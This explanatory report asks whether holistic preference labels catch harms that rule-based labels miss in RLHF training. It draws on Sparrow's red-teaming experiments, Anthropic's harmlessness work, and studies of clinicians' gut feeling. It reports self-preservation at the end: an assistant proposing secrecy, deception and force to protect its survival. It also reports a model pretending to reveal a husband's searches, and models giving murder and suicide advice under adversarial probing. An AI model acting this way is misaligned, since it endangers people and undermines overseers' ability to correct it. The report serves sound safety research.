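# Can holistic preference labels catch the harms that rule-based labels miss?

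## How do the two kinds of label record harm?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that learn to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then train them further on human judgements of their answers. Raters are the people whom developers pay or ask for these judgements, and they give two main kinds of label. To give a rule-based label, a rater decides whether an answer breaks one written rule or meets one written criterion. To give a holistic preference label, a rater compares two or more answers to the same request and decides which is better overall, without judging each criterion separately.

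No list of rules covers every way an answer can do harm. People often argue that holistic preference labels make up for this, because raters will mark down a dangerous answer even if no rule forbids it. Whether the labels do this depends on what raters notice and how much they mind it. It also depends on what each kind of label can record and how training uses that record.

### From judgements to behaviour

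The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. The developer first trains the model to answer questions, because a raw language model may instead continue with whatever text tends to surround such questions on the internet. Next, the developer samples answers from this model, collects raters' judgements of them and trains a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score for any answer. In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Raters take no part in this step and influence the assistant only through the score, so a concern that they never recorded in a label cannot affect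 the assistant's training.

The design is roundabout because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes.

Most reward models learn from preference labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The formula P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) gives the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B to the same request. Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. If A scores 1 point higher, the formula predicts that raters will pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher,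 about 95%. The formula assumes that every answer has an underlying strength, equal to e^r, and that A's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

The developer trains the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs that raters have judged. This loss measures how badly the model's scores, r, predict the raters' choices. For a single pair, it is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

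The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so the scale has no natural zero and no point below which an answer counts as dangerous. The reward model can therefore learn from a preference label that B is better than A, but not whether A is bad.

Rule-based labels can be applied to a single answer, without comparing it to another. A model trained on them estimates how likely a rater would be to find that the answer breaks the rule. Developers can use both kinds of label. For Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained separate reward models on preferences and on rule violations, then added their scores during reinforcement learning (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022).

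### One harmful answer, labelled twice

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a former colleague has moved and stopped replying to him, and asks how to find where she lives now. Answer A is a warm, well-organised guide to working out her address from public records and her photographs. Answer B declines to trace her and offers to help write a message that a mutual friend could pass on. Answer A is the harmful one, because it could help a stalker find her.

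A rater who gives rule-based labels judges answer A against one rule at a time. Sparrow, for example, has 23 rules. Answer A contains no threats or financial advice, so it follows "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". It also follows the rules on harassment, which concern the assistant's own language, because that language is friendly. Raters chose from five steps between "definitely break" and "definitely follow", which the researchers later reduced to break or follow, discarding the unsure ratings. Answer A would pass every specific rule on the list. Glaese and colleagues knew about this gap. They left out doxing, the exposure of someone's private details, because they could not see how to write a rule for it. A rater who finds answer A alarming therefore has no way to record the concern. If the list had included "Do not help a user locate a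 private individual", the same rater would have marked that rule as broken, and the label would have identified the specific harm regardless of what answer B looked like.

With a holistic preference label, the rater sees A and B together and may choose on any grounds. If she picks B because she is thinking of the colleague, her label counts against a harm that no rule mentions, which is the appeal of using holistic labels as a backstop. But the label records only that she preferred B to A, and it would be the same if she had picked B because it was shorter or because A's cheerfulness grated on her. Another rater might put himself in the user's place, want the question answered, and pick A, in which case the harmful answer enters the data as the preferred one.

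The reward model must infer from thousands of such pairs what the preferred answers have in common. Suppose it had scored A 1 point above B, and so predicted that 73% of raters would choose A. Training on the label "B over A" lowers A's score and raises B's, and it also changes the scores of other answers that resemble them. The relevant similarity could be revealing where somebody lives or being long, and only the other pairs in the data can settle which. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in any reward for a complete response, which may obscure which part of the response caused the failure. Breaking the objective into separate checklist items gives the model more information to learn from.

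If both answers guide the user to the address, the rater still has to pick one. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in preference data is only better than the alternatives shown, and may itself be wrong.

How well preference labels record harm also depends heavily on what the instructions tell raters to compare. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran two separate tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, with "harmful" left for them to interpret. The second task is also a comparison, but unlike an ordinary preference task, it asks directly about harm. In the OpenAI experiments in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*,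 Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used preference data from annotators who ranked answers solely on helpfulness. A separate reward for safety came from a language model that judged yes-or-no statements about each answer. Such helpfulness-only preferences are poor at catching harm because the instructions direct raters' attention away from it.

### Four signals that share a name

Writers use "holistic" loosely. The survey of rubric-guided training applies the word to rubrics that score a complete response for safety and helpfulness, which is nearly the opposite of simply choosing between two answers. Four signals tend to be called holistic, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

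The usual preference label is a forced choice between answers, though some versions allow ties. Bai and colleagues had raters mark their preference on an eight-step scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie, and used only which answer won for training. Arena, a public site where people compare answers from anonymous models, does allow ties, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also accounts for them. A tie doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were terrible. Sparrow's raters could also mark all the answers in a comparison as low quality.

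An overall harm rating directly measures how harmful a rater considers a single answer. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators with experience in safety evaluation scored answers from 0, "Completely Unsafe", to 5, "Completely Safe", based on whether the answers posed any harm, danger or ethical concern. They scored helpfulness separately, so a rater could give the guide to the colleague's address a 1 for safety and still rate it as very helpful. Some overall harm ratings look like rule-based labels. Sparrow's list of rules included one, added for an experiment, against statements "that could be considered harmful", which leaves the rater to decide what kinds of harm count. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) scored medical answers from −2 to +2 on Harmlessness. Harmlessness is one item in a rubric, but it is broad enough to cover any dangerous recommendation,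 so this report counts it as an overall rating.

A user's thumbs-up also applies to a single answer, but the person who asked the question gives the rating. Lambert calls this one of the most common ways to collect feedback on models in public use, and some training algorithms can learn from these ratings without pairing them. Nobody tells the user what to look for. In the example, the user wanted an address and answer A gave him a way to find it, so he would probably give it a thumbs-up, and the former colleague, who bears the harm, can't rate it.

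An expert's free impression is what a specialist reports after reading an answer, with no scale or list to fill in. It can carry more information than the other three signals. Someone who works with victims of stalking might read answer A, name the danger, and point to the sentence that creates it. But a Bradley–Terry reward model cannot train on prose, so someone must first turn the impression into a choice, a score or a new rule. An expert's judgement counts as a free impression only if it is given without a fixed form. The more than 730 clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* used fixed forms, and together supplied over 376,000 rubric ratings and 26,804 blinded choices between two answers.

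These differences limit what a given experiment can prove. If people reliably spot a hidden danger when a researcher asks them whether an answer is harmful, that supports the overall harm rating. It does not show that the same people would think of the danger when asked only which of two answers is better, or that they would give it more weight than a clearer explanation.

### Counting what the rules miss

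A rule gap is a kind of harm that no rule in the current list covers, as doxing was for Sparrow. Harmful answers also get past the rules when a suitable rule exists but the rater misapplies it or reads too fast. Almost any second reading would catch some of these mistakes, even one by another rater with the same list. But until somebody writes a new rule, only a judgement that does not depend on the list can find a harm that falls in a gap.

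For a backstop, the figure to know is the residual catch rate: of the harmful answers that the rules miss, the share that the second check catches. Written as a conditional probability, it is

P(second check catches the answer | the answer is harmful and the rules missed it)

The second check also has an ordinary catch rate, which covers all harmful answers, including those the rules have already caught. This rate can be very different from the check's catch rate on the harmful answers that the rules missed.

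How many of the harms missed by the rules are caught by overall judgement depends on whether the two checks tend to miss the same answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are harmful and the rules catch 900 of them, leaving 100. If overall judgement catches 60% of harms whether or not the rules catch them, it finds 60 of the remaining 100, and 40 harmful answers get past both checks. Now suppose that whatever hid those 100 from the rules also tends to hide them from people, perhaps because it takes training in pharmacology to see what is wrong with them. If the rate for these answers falls to 20%, overall judgement finds 20, and 80 get past both checks.

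Overall judgement can also raise false alarms by marking harmless answers as harmful. If it does this to 5% of the 9,000 harmless answers, it adds 450 false alarms, whether the residual catch rate is 60% or 20%. This example assumes for simplicity that the rules flag no harmless answers, and that a reviewer follows up every alarm about an answer the rules passed. At a residual catch rate of 60%, the reviewer has 510 alarms to check, of which 60 are real harms, or roughly one in nine. At 20%, there are 470 alarms and 20 real harms, fewer than one in twenty.

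A study could easily fail to tell these situations apart. In the worse one, overall judgement might still catch 580 of the 900 harms that the rules caught, along with 20 of the 100 that they missed. A researcher who counted all 1,000 harms together would report a catch rate of 60% and not notice the problem. That 60% is compatible with any catch rate from 0% to 100% among the harms that the rules missed, because the 600 catches could include none of those 100 harms or all of them. To measure how well overall judgement works as a backstop, a researcher has to look only at the harmful answers that the rules missed.

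What counts as a catch also depends on the signal. A harmful answer can count as caught if its overall harm rating falls below an agreed threshold or if it gets a thumbs-down. In a forced choice, the nearest equivalent is that it loses to a harmless answer. But one answer in every pair has to lose, so a rater who chose at random would catch half the harmful answers in such pairs. A 60% catch rate would be respectable for a harm rating with few false alarms, but it is only a little better than chance for forced choices between two answers. The 5% false-alarm rate does not carry over to forced choices either, because one answer in a pair of harmless answers always loses, even if nobody thought it harmful.

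## Why expect an overall judgement to catch what a rule misses?

Developers write their rules before they see the answers, so they can forbid only the harms they have thought of and can put into words. But people often recognise a wrong before they can name the principle behind it. A rater who reads the guide to finding the former colleague's address may feel at once that it is a bad answer, and a holistic preference label lets her vote on that feeling even if she realises only later, or never, that the problem is that it exposes a private person.

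In the strongest version of the argument, raters may catch harms that the rules miss because they see the actual answer, while the rule-writers had to guess what it would be. Raters don't need to be wiser than the rule-writers, or right about most answers. A second check that caught a third of the harmful answers the rules missed would be worth adding, provided it raised few false alarms.

Several AI researchers have defended parts of this argument. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that human values are "too complex to describe with simple rules". By values they mean people's full set of detailed preferences, not general goals such as happiness or loyalty. They add that values are hard to separate from facts about the world. For instance, a rule that mentions gender works only if the model applying it can recognise gender accurately,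 which commercial classifiers have had trouble doing.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued for asking people instead. They expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They therefore left the meaning of "harmful" largely to their crowdworkers, and hoped that a variety of views would make up for labels that nobody had closely checked. The basic instructions did tell workers to provoke obnoxious, offensive and harmful statements, and a later message to the regular workers suggested treating confident factual errors as harmful too. The researchers also thought that patching failures one at a time would treat only the visible symptoms and create a false sense of security.

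Their results only partly support the argument. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether people disagreed about grave harms or only about close calls. Still, a developer who relies on common sense to define harm has to consider whose common sense the labels reflect.

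A second result gives more reason to doubt the backstop. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful of two answers. The likely reason is that workers collecting the harm data were trying to get harmful answers from the assistant, so the more compliant answer was usually the more harmful one. Under the expanded instructions for the helpfulness task, the assistant was supposed to politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. But workers on that task mostly asked for ordinary help, and the reward model learned from their choices to favour compliance. Adding the comparisons in which workers had answered a direct question about harm produced a reward model that could judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the assistant trained on both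 sets of data was significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

So raters' intuitions about harm did reach the assistant, but mainly through a task that asked for them.

### Rules and standards in law

Legislators face a similar choice. They can set a speed limit, or they can forbid driving at an unreasonable speed and leave courts to decide what that means. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first a rule, because lawmakers settle its content before anyone acts, and the second a standard, because a court settles its content afterwards. A simple rule is underinclusive if it allows conduct it should forbid, and overinclusive if it forbids conduct that does no harm. Sparrow's list of rules had both faults. It allowed the guide to the colleague's address, and its ban on financial advice would apply even to a sensible suggestion to keep one's receipts.

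Rules also take lawmakers more work to write than standards do, but they are easier to apply, because everyone who uses a standard must work out what it requires each time. Rules therefore suit conduct that comes up constantly, where drafting a rule once saves work many times, and standards suit rare or varied conduct. This fits the backstop argument well, since a developer can write rules for common harms and leave unusual ones to overall judgement.

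But Kaplow also separates when the law gets its content from how finely it distinguishes between cases, two questions that people tend to confuse. He draws the distinction again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). Rules can be very detailed and standards can be crude. If a short list of rules misses more harms than a thoughtful rater does, the list may just be too short, and the developer could fix that by writing a longer one. But no one can write a rule against a harm that nobody foresaw, so the case for judging afterwards is strongest for those harms.

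The comparison with courts also makes raters seem better equipped than they are. A judge hears arguments from both sides, applies a legal standard, and gives reasons that later courts can follow. A rater giving an overall harm rating at least knows she is judging harm. A holistic preference label has no named standard and no reasons attached, so nobody can learn from it what the missing rule should have been.

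### Gut feeling about sick children

Medicine offers a rare direct test of whether a vague sense of unease can catch what a more orderly assessment has missed. In 2004, researchers recruited children who came to general practitioners and community paediatricians in Flanders with an acute illness. At the end of each visit, the doctor recorded a clinical impression, which was a judgement of whether the illness was serious, based on the child's history, appearance and examination. The doctor also recorded any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor could not say why. The researchers then used hospital records to identify which children had been seriously ill.

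Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, analysed 3,890 of these cases. Doctors had judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of those later went into hospital with a serious infection. For two of the six, the doctor had recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong. Doctors recorded the same feeling about 44 children who had no serious infection.

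As a backstop, gut feeling thus had a residual catch rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. The ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, was 25.5, so a gut feeling was about 25 times as common among the seriously ill children as among the others. A child's chance of having a serious infection was 0.2% before taking gut feeling into account, and about 4% if there was a gut feeling. A practice that followed up every gut feeling would have examined 46 children again to find two who needed hospital, which most parents would probably consider worthwhile.

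But these figures are based on very few children. If the doctors had felt uneasy about one fewer of the six, the catch rate would have been 17%. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals run from 4% to 100% for the catch rate and from 7.9 to 82 for the likelihood ratio.

These figures cover only cases that the first check had passed, but the conditions were more favourable than those in which most raters work. The doctors were trained and had the child in front of them. They were asked directly about their unease and recorded it in a separate box, so they did not have to weigh it against anything else. The first check was also an overall judgement by the same doctor, not a list of rules. The study therefore shows that unease can add something to a considered assessment, which is a little different from adding something to a checklist.

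Unlike raters, the doctors could also hear from someone who knew the patient. Apart from convulsions, which were rare, the strongest trigger for a gut feeling was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike the child's earlier ones. That concern multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. Much of what the doctors called intuition may have come from listening to parents. A rater reading the guide to the colleague's address sees only the text and can't hear from anyone who knows the colleague or why she stopped replying.

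Later research has been less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians who had a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors linked to gut feeling, including the child's symptoms and examination findings, the feeling was no longer associated with a return visit for worsening illness. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, a study in a paediatric emergency department, also found that gut feeling was of limited use for prediction, especially when it came from junior doctors, although a feeling that the child would be fine was more informative.

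These results suggest that much of a gut feeling comes from signs that a good list could include. Van den Bruel and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that a doctor's odds of having a gut feeling that differed from the clinical impression fell by about 5% with each extra year of experience, and that experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than beginners'. They think doctors gradually learn to include whatever triggers the feeling in their conscious assessment. If the same is true of raters, it would be useful to find out what caused their unease and write a rule for it.

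Someone also has to act on the unease. In the Flemish study, 21 children were admitted to hospital with serious infections. Doctors had not referred nine of them at the first visit, although in four of those nine cases they had a gut feeling that something serious was wrong. A systematic review of factors that delay hospital admission also notes that general practitioners did not always act on the feeling. In 2025, some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about an update to GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway.

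### Checklists, global ratings and formulas

Medical schools have tried both kinds of label on their students. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move between stations and treat actors who play patients. Examiners can score each candidate with a checklist of things to do or ask, or with a global rating of overall performance.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared global ratings with checklist scores for psychiatric interviews by medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors. The experienced doctors earned the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores. A plausible explanation is that experts identify the main problem quickly and skip questions that would earn a beginner marks. A checklist can therefore penalise the most skilled people as well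 as miss what matters.

This finding has not held up generally. Later comparisons found that at most stations, checklist scores rose with training about as much as global ratings did. The finding also concerns skill rather than danger, and the global ratings came from examiners who knew what good practice looked like. An ordinary rater who gives medical advice an overall mark may know much less than whoever wrote the rules.

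Psychologists who study prediction are more sceptical of overall judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether experts predict better by weighing up a case in their heads or by putting the facts into a formula. The formula usually did as well or better. By 1996 William Grove and his colleagues had gathered 136 studies comparing the two methods, and informal judgement did better in no more than 5% of them, according to Meehl's preface of that year, which is partly reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Formulas have the advantage of giving the same fact the same weight every time, whereas people change their minds from one day to the next and let irrelevant details sway them.

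Doctors have done better against formulas in diagnosis than Meehl's summary suggests. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for combining symptoms and test results into a diagnosis were rarely superior to a doctor's judgement. Usually one method missed fewer cases of disease and the other raised fewer false alarms, and the rule did not do better on both counts in any comparison. The review found few studies, however, and suggested that a rule might do more good as an aid to judgement than as a replacement.

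Overall judgement is meant as a backstop for cases where a formula lacks the fact that matters, and neither body of work quite addresses this use. Most of these studies compared how well people and formulas predicted a known outcome, such as whether a patient had a particular disease. If a developer already knows which harm to look for, the studies give her good reason to write the criterion down and apply it consistently.

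Meehl gave an example, which the encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl* calls the "broken leg" scenario. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who then learns that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, despite its excellent record, because broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in it. Harms that rules miss are similar. The rules give the right verdict on thousands of ordinary answers but the wrong one on an answer with some unusual feature, and a person who sees that feature should overrule them.

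The broken leg example is persuasive because everyone can see a broken leg and agrees that it would keep someone from going out for the evening. Many suspected exceptions are less clear, and in 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in the journal *Science* that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. The guide to the colleague's address is somewhat like the broken leg because any reader can see what it is for, but most readers would miss a slightly wrong drug dose.

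A formula can also take someone's overall judgement as an input. *How well do clinical prediction rules perform in identifying serious infections* used data from several countries to test rules for spotting seriously ill children. Where serious infection is rare, the best rule for ruling it out combined the child's age, temperature, breathlessness and diarrhoea with the doctor's gut feeling. None of the rules was perfect, and those that missed the fewest sick children tended to flag many healthy ones.

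### Intuitions about right and wrong

Doctors' feelings concern facts that hospital records can confirm, but whether an answer is harmful is partly a moral question. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people reach most moral judgements by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. He drew on interviews in which students heard about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret, and come to no harm. Many students called this wrong and cited dangers that the story had already ruled out. When the interviewer reminded them of this, they ran out of reasons but kept to their verdict, a state Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

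If Haidt is right, a developer who builds rules from the reasons people give will leave out some of what they object to, and only their verdicts will contain it. That would strongly support the backstop argument. But the researchers wrote the story of Julie and Mark so that nobody in it suffers. A rater who reacts to an answer the way people react to that story would be reporting a broken taboo, which is a false alarm if the aim is to find harm. Raters may also miss real harm, and that error may matter more. Advice that slowly makes a lonely user dependent on the assistant can be polite and kind throughout, so it may not trigger a rater's intuition.

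Haidt's critics dispute how independent intuition is of reasoning. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied in 2003 that people shape their intuitions by earlier reasoning, for instance by deciding what to pay attention to or by trying to see a situation from another person's side. In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman questioned whether people were really dumbfounded. They found that many people did not believe the siblings would be unharmed, and so had a reason for their verdict.

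The critics' account makes raters' intuitions look more trustworthy as a backstop, because it holds that an objection usually reflects some harm the person believes in. It also makes those intuitions look less necessary, because a developer can ask a rater who has a reason what it is and turn her reply into a rule. Overall judgement is irreplaceable only where people react reliably to real harms and still cannot explain themselves, and the research on gut feeling suggests that with experience they often can.

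### What the sceptics doubt

Few sceptics believe that anyone can write a complete list of rules. Irving and Askell also started from the premise that no one can, but they did not assume that people's answers to questions would reveal their values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines human values, roughly, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups. A rater who picks between two answers in a minute or so has not reflected much, and some psychologists would add that she may be making up her preference on the spot. Irving and Askell argued that the uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias "can only be resolved empirically through experimentation". They wanted AI developers to work with social scientists to find out when people judge well.

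Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separate problems that better practice might solve from those they regard as fundamental to the method. They class mistakes by hurried or careless raters as solvable, but they class as fundamental people's inability to judge performance on difficult tasks well and the risk that an assistant's answers will mislead them. A developer could remedy carelessness with better pay and more time, but more time will not help a rater who doesn't know that two medicines interact, and it may not help a rater already persuaded by a fluent answer.

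Bai and colleagues saw a mild version of this. They told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and warned them to be suspicious of web links, because the assistant had no internet access and often made links up. Workers still often preferred answers with links that didn't work, which the researchers thought were probably among the easiest falsehoods to expose.

Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward model cannot represent the values of people who disagree, and that it can learn the wrong lesson even when every label is correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also reports that current methods often learn what correlates with people's feedback rather than what causes it. For example, one of Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred a polished but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance.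 Anthropic's researchers had written both answers to test the model, which may have done badly partly because it was trained only on text written by models.

### Four premises

It is therefore not enough that the rules are incomplete and people are perceptive. Four things have to be true for overall judgement to make an assistant safer where the rules have gaps.

1. The rater notices the harm. She has to spot it in a text that she may read quickly, on a subject that she may not know, and usually without anyone telling her to look for it.
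2. She gives it more weight than the answer's attractions. She may see the danger in the guide to the colleague's address and still choose it for its clarity.
3. She has a label that can record it. A forced choice between two answers that both lead to the address cannot.
4. The reward model learns it. Enough labels must point the same way for the model to lower its scores for other answers that do the same harm.

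Each step can lose information that the previous step kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 raters compare a harmful answer with a harmless one, and that the harmful answer is better written. Sixty raters notice the harm. Of these, 42 think it outweighs the better writing and vote for the harmless answer, while 18 vote for the harmful one. Of the 40 who don't notice the harm, 30 vote for the harmful answer and 10 for the harmless one. The harmless answer wins by 52 votes to 48. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that matched these votes exactly would score the harmless answer only 0.08 points higher. Training with that reward model would do almost nothing to steer the assistant away from the harm, even though most raters noticed it.

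## How often does an open question turn up harms outside the rules?

While developing Sparrow in 2022, DeepMind's researchers tested whether raters would notice harms that nobody had listed. They asked some raters whether the assistant had broken a particular rule and others whether it had done anything harmful at all, then counted the harms that only the open question turned up.

### How DeepMind used its raters

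Sparrow started as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers made Chinchilla behave like an assistant by starting each prompt with a sample conversation in which a polite assistant answers some questions and declines others. They gave raters two tasks. In the preference task, a rater read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible replies. In adversarial probing, a rater saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then judged whether it had.

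The data from each task trained a separate reward model. The rule reward model takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates how likely it is that the assistant broke that rule, so one model can cover the whole list. Sparrow was trained with reinforcement learning on both models' scores, and the reward models then chose the best of eight candidate replies. With both methods in use, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so.

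Glaese and colleagues wrote their harm rules from published research on harmful language and did not try to make the list complete. To find out what a broader question would add, they collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted Chinchilla, before any training on raters' judgements. In 538 of these, raters tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break Sparrow's general rule against statements "that could be considered harmful", and their instructions listed the specific rules as examples of harm. Some conversations began from a less safe sample conversation, which made it easier to make the model break a rule.

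Other raters then judged all 1,078 conversations against every rule, including the general one. These labels were collected more carefully than most preference labels. Two people judged each conversation on each rule, and nobody judged more than five rules on the same conversation, to avoid fatigue. The raters were UK residents with university degrees who had to pass comprehension checks.

### What the open question found

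At least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted the general rule, or about 3.4%, contained a harm that no specific rule covered. Elsewhere the paper gives the total as 540 without explaining the difference. With that total, the share would be about 3.5%.

The researchers first narrowed the 566 to 36 candidates. In 31 of them, the rater who had held the conversation judged it harmful, but the two later raters had not both marked any specific rule as broken. In the other five, the original rater saw no harm, but both later raters judged the conversation harmful overall without agreeing that it broke a specific rule. An author of the paper then read the candidates and confirmed 19.

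Some of these harms were serious. The model gave advice on killing or poisoning people in five cases and on suicide in three. It twice failed to refer a suicidal user to a helpline and once failed to warn a user who seemed to be the target of grooming. It also pretended to reveal the recent Google searches of a user's husband, which it could not see. Others were minor, such as recommending white lies or remarking that some people look funny. The published list adds up to 20 harms, perhaps because one conversation contained two.

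Glaese and colleagues say all of these harms were either misinformation or information hazards, where the danger comes from what the model reveals. But one item on their list, a racially motivated slander, seems to fit neither category. It also seems to break Sparrow's existing rule against hateful comments about a person's identity, so the later raters may have misapplied the rule.

The result partly supports the backstop argument. People who were asked a vague question found serious harms that the rules did not cover, and just over half of the candidates were confirmed, so they were worth checking. But the rules did not forbid helping someone commit murder, an obvious gap that a developer could have filled with a few more minutes of thought and no raters. The 3.4% therefore reflects how short the list of rules was as well as how perceptive the raters were.

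Only five of the 36 candidates came from the later raters' verdicts alone, so the person who had tried to provoke the harm must have flagged at least 14 of the 19. That person knew which harm they were trying to provoke, an advantage that a rater reading someone else's conversation doesn't have.

The raters found harms outside the rules in 3.4% of the 566 conversations, but we can't tell what share of such harms they caught, because nobody knows how many there were. If there were 25, the raters caught 76% of them, and if there were 190, they caught 10%. The researchers were right to write "at least", because their filter would have missed any conversation that only one of the later raters thought harmful. To measure that share, they would have needed to plant a known number of unlisted harms or have specialists read every conversation.

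### The cost of asking openly

Raters agreed with one another less about the general rule than about the specific ones. Glaese and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose raters call 20% of conversations harmful. Two raters who each picked that 20% at random would disagree on about 32% of conversations. An alpha of 0.53 would mean that they disagreed on about 15%, and an alpha of 0.37 that they disagreed on about 20%.

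Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.37 for the general rule (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.46). It was 0.53 for the specific rules (0.47 to 0.59) after the researchers merged the separate judgements into one verdict on whether the model broke any of them. Merging may overstate agreement on the specific rules, because two raters count as agreeing if one saw a threat and the other saw an insult. Agreement was also low for some of the subtler specific rules, such as the one against microaggressions, which are small slights against marginalised groups. Preference labels were not much more consistent than labels for the general rule, with an alpha of 0.44 when raters chose the best of three replies.

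Low agreement between raters is a particular problem when holistic labels are used as a backstop to rules. If only one rater notices that a user is being groomed, a majority vote or an average could discard that correct warning. A developer who wants to keep such warnings has to follow up flags from a single rater, which means checking more false alarms.

The open question also made raters less likely to look for some harms that were on the list. Raters who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than raters who targeted harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which people seldom thought of when looking for harm, even though their instructions mentioned it. An open question turns up harms that come readily to mind, such as poison or suicide. Harms that don't feel like harms are easy to overlook, and many of the harms missing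 from a longer list of rules are likely to be of that kind.

Glaese and colleagues also compared two automatic classifiers: the rule reward model, which checks each rule in turn, and a general classifier, which made a single prediction of whether a conversation was unsafe. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen rule-breaking conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The rule reward model scored 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69.

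The researchers trained both classifiers on the 538 conversations about specific rules and left out the answers to the open question. They tested whether the classifiers could tell if a conversation broke any specific rule. The result is good evidence that a model detects listed harms better when it can read the list, although the two classifiers also produced their verdicts differently, which may explain part of the gap. Neither classifier was trained or tested on unlisted harms, so the result doesn't show how well either would detect them.

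### Why this is not evidence about preferences

Every rater in the experiment was either trying to cause harm or answering a direct question about it, so the 19 finds are evidence for overall harm ratings, not for preference labels. The 3.4% rate also can't be used to estimate how often unlisted harms occur in ordinary use, where most people aren't trying to provoke them.

Sparrow's preference labels offer some evidence, though only about listed harms. When the researchers used preference scores alone in reinforcement learning, people liked the assistant's replies much more than the starting model's, but the assistant broke more rules under probing. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations. Glaese and colleagues suggest that some violations persisted partly because many of the preference raters had never done the probing or rule-rating tasks and "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses".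 If preference raters overlook harms that the developer has already written down, they will probably overlook unlisted harms too.

### Asking a language model instead

Developers can also ask an open question of an LLM grader, a language model that judges answers. In Constitutional AI, the grader chooses the better of two answers according to a written principle, and its choices replace human raters' comparisons about harm. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single broad principle could replace a list of specific ones.

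The research began with a weakness in human feedback. Anthropic's earlier assistants rarely said anything overtly harmful, but some showed subtler problems. When one trained only on comparisons of helpfulness was asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it proposed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force.

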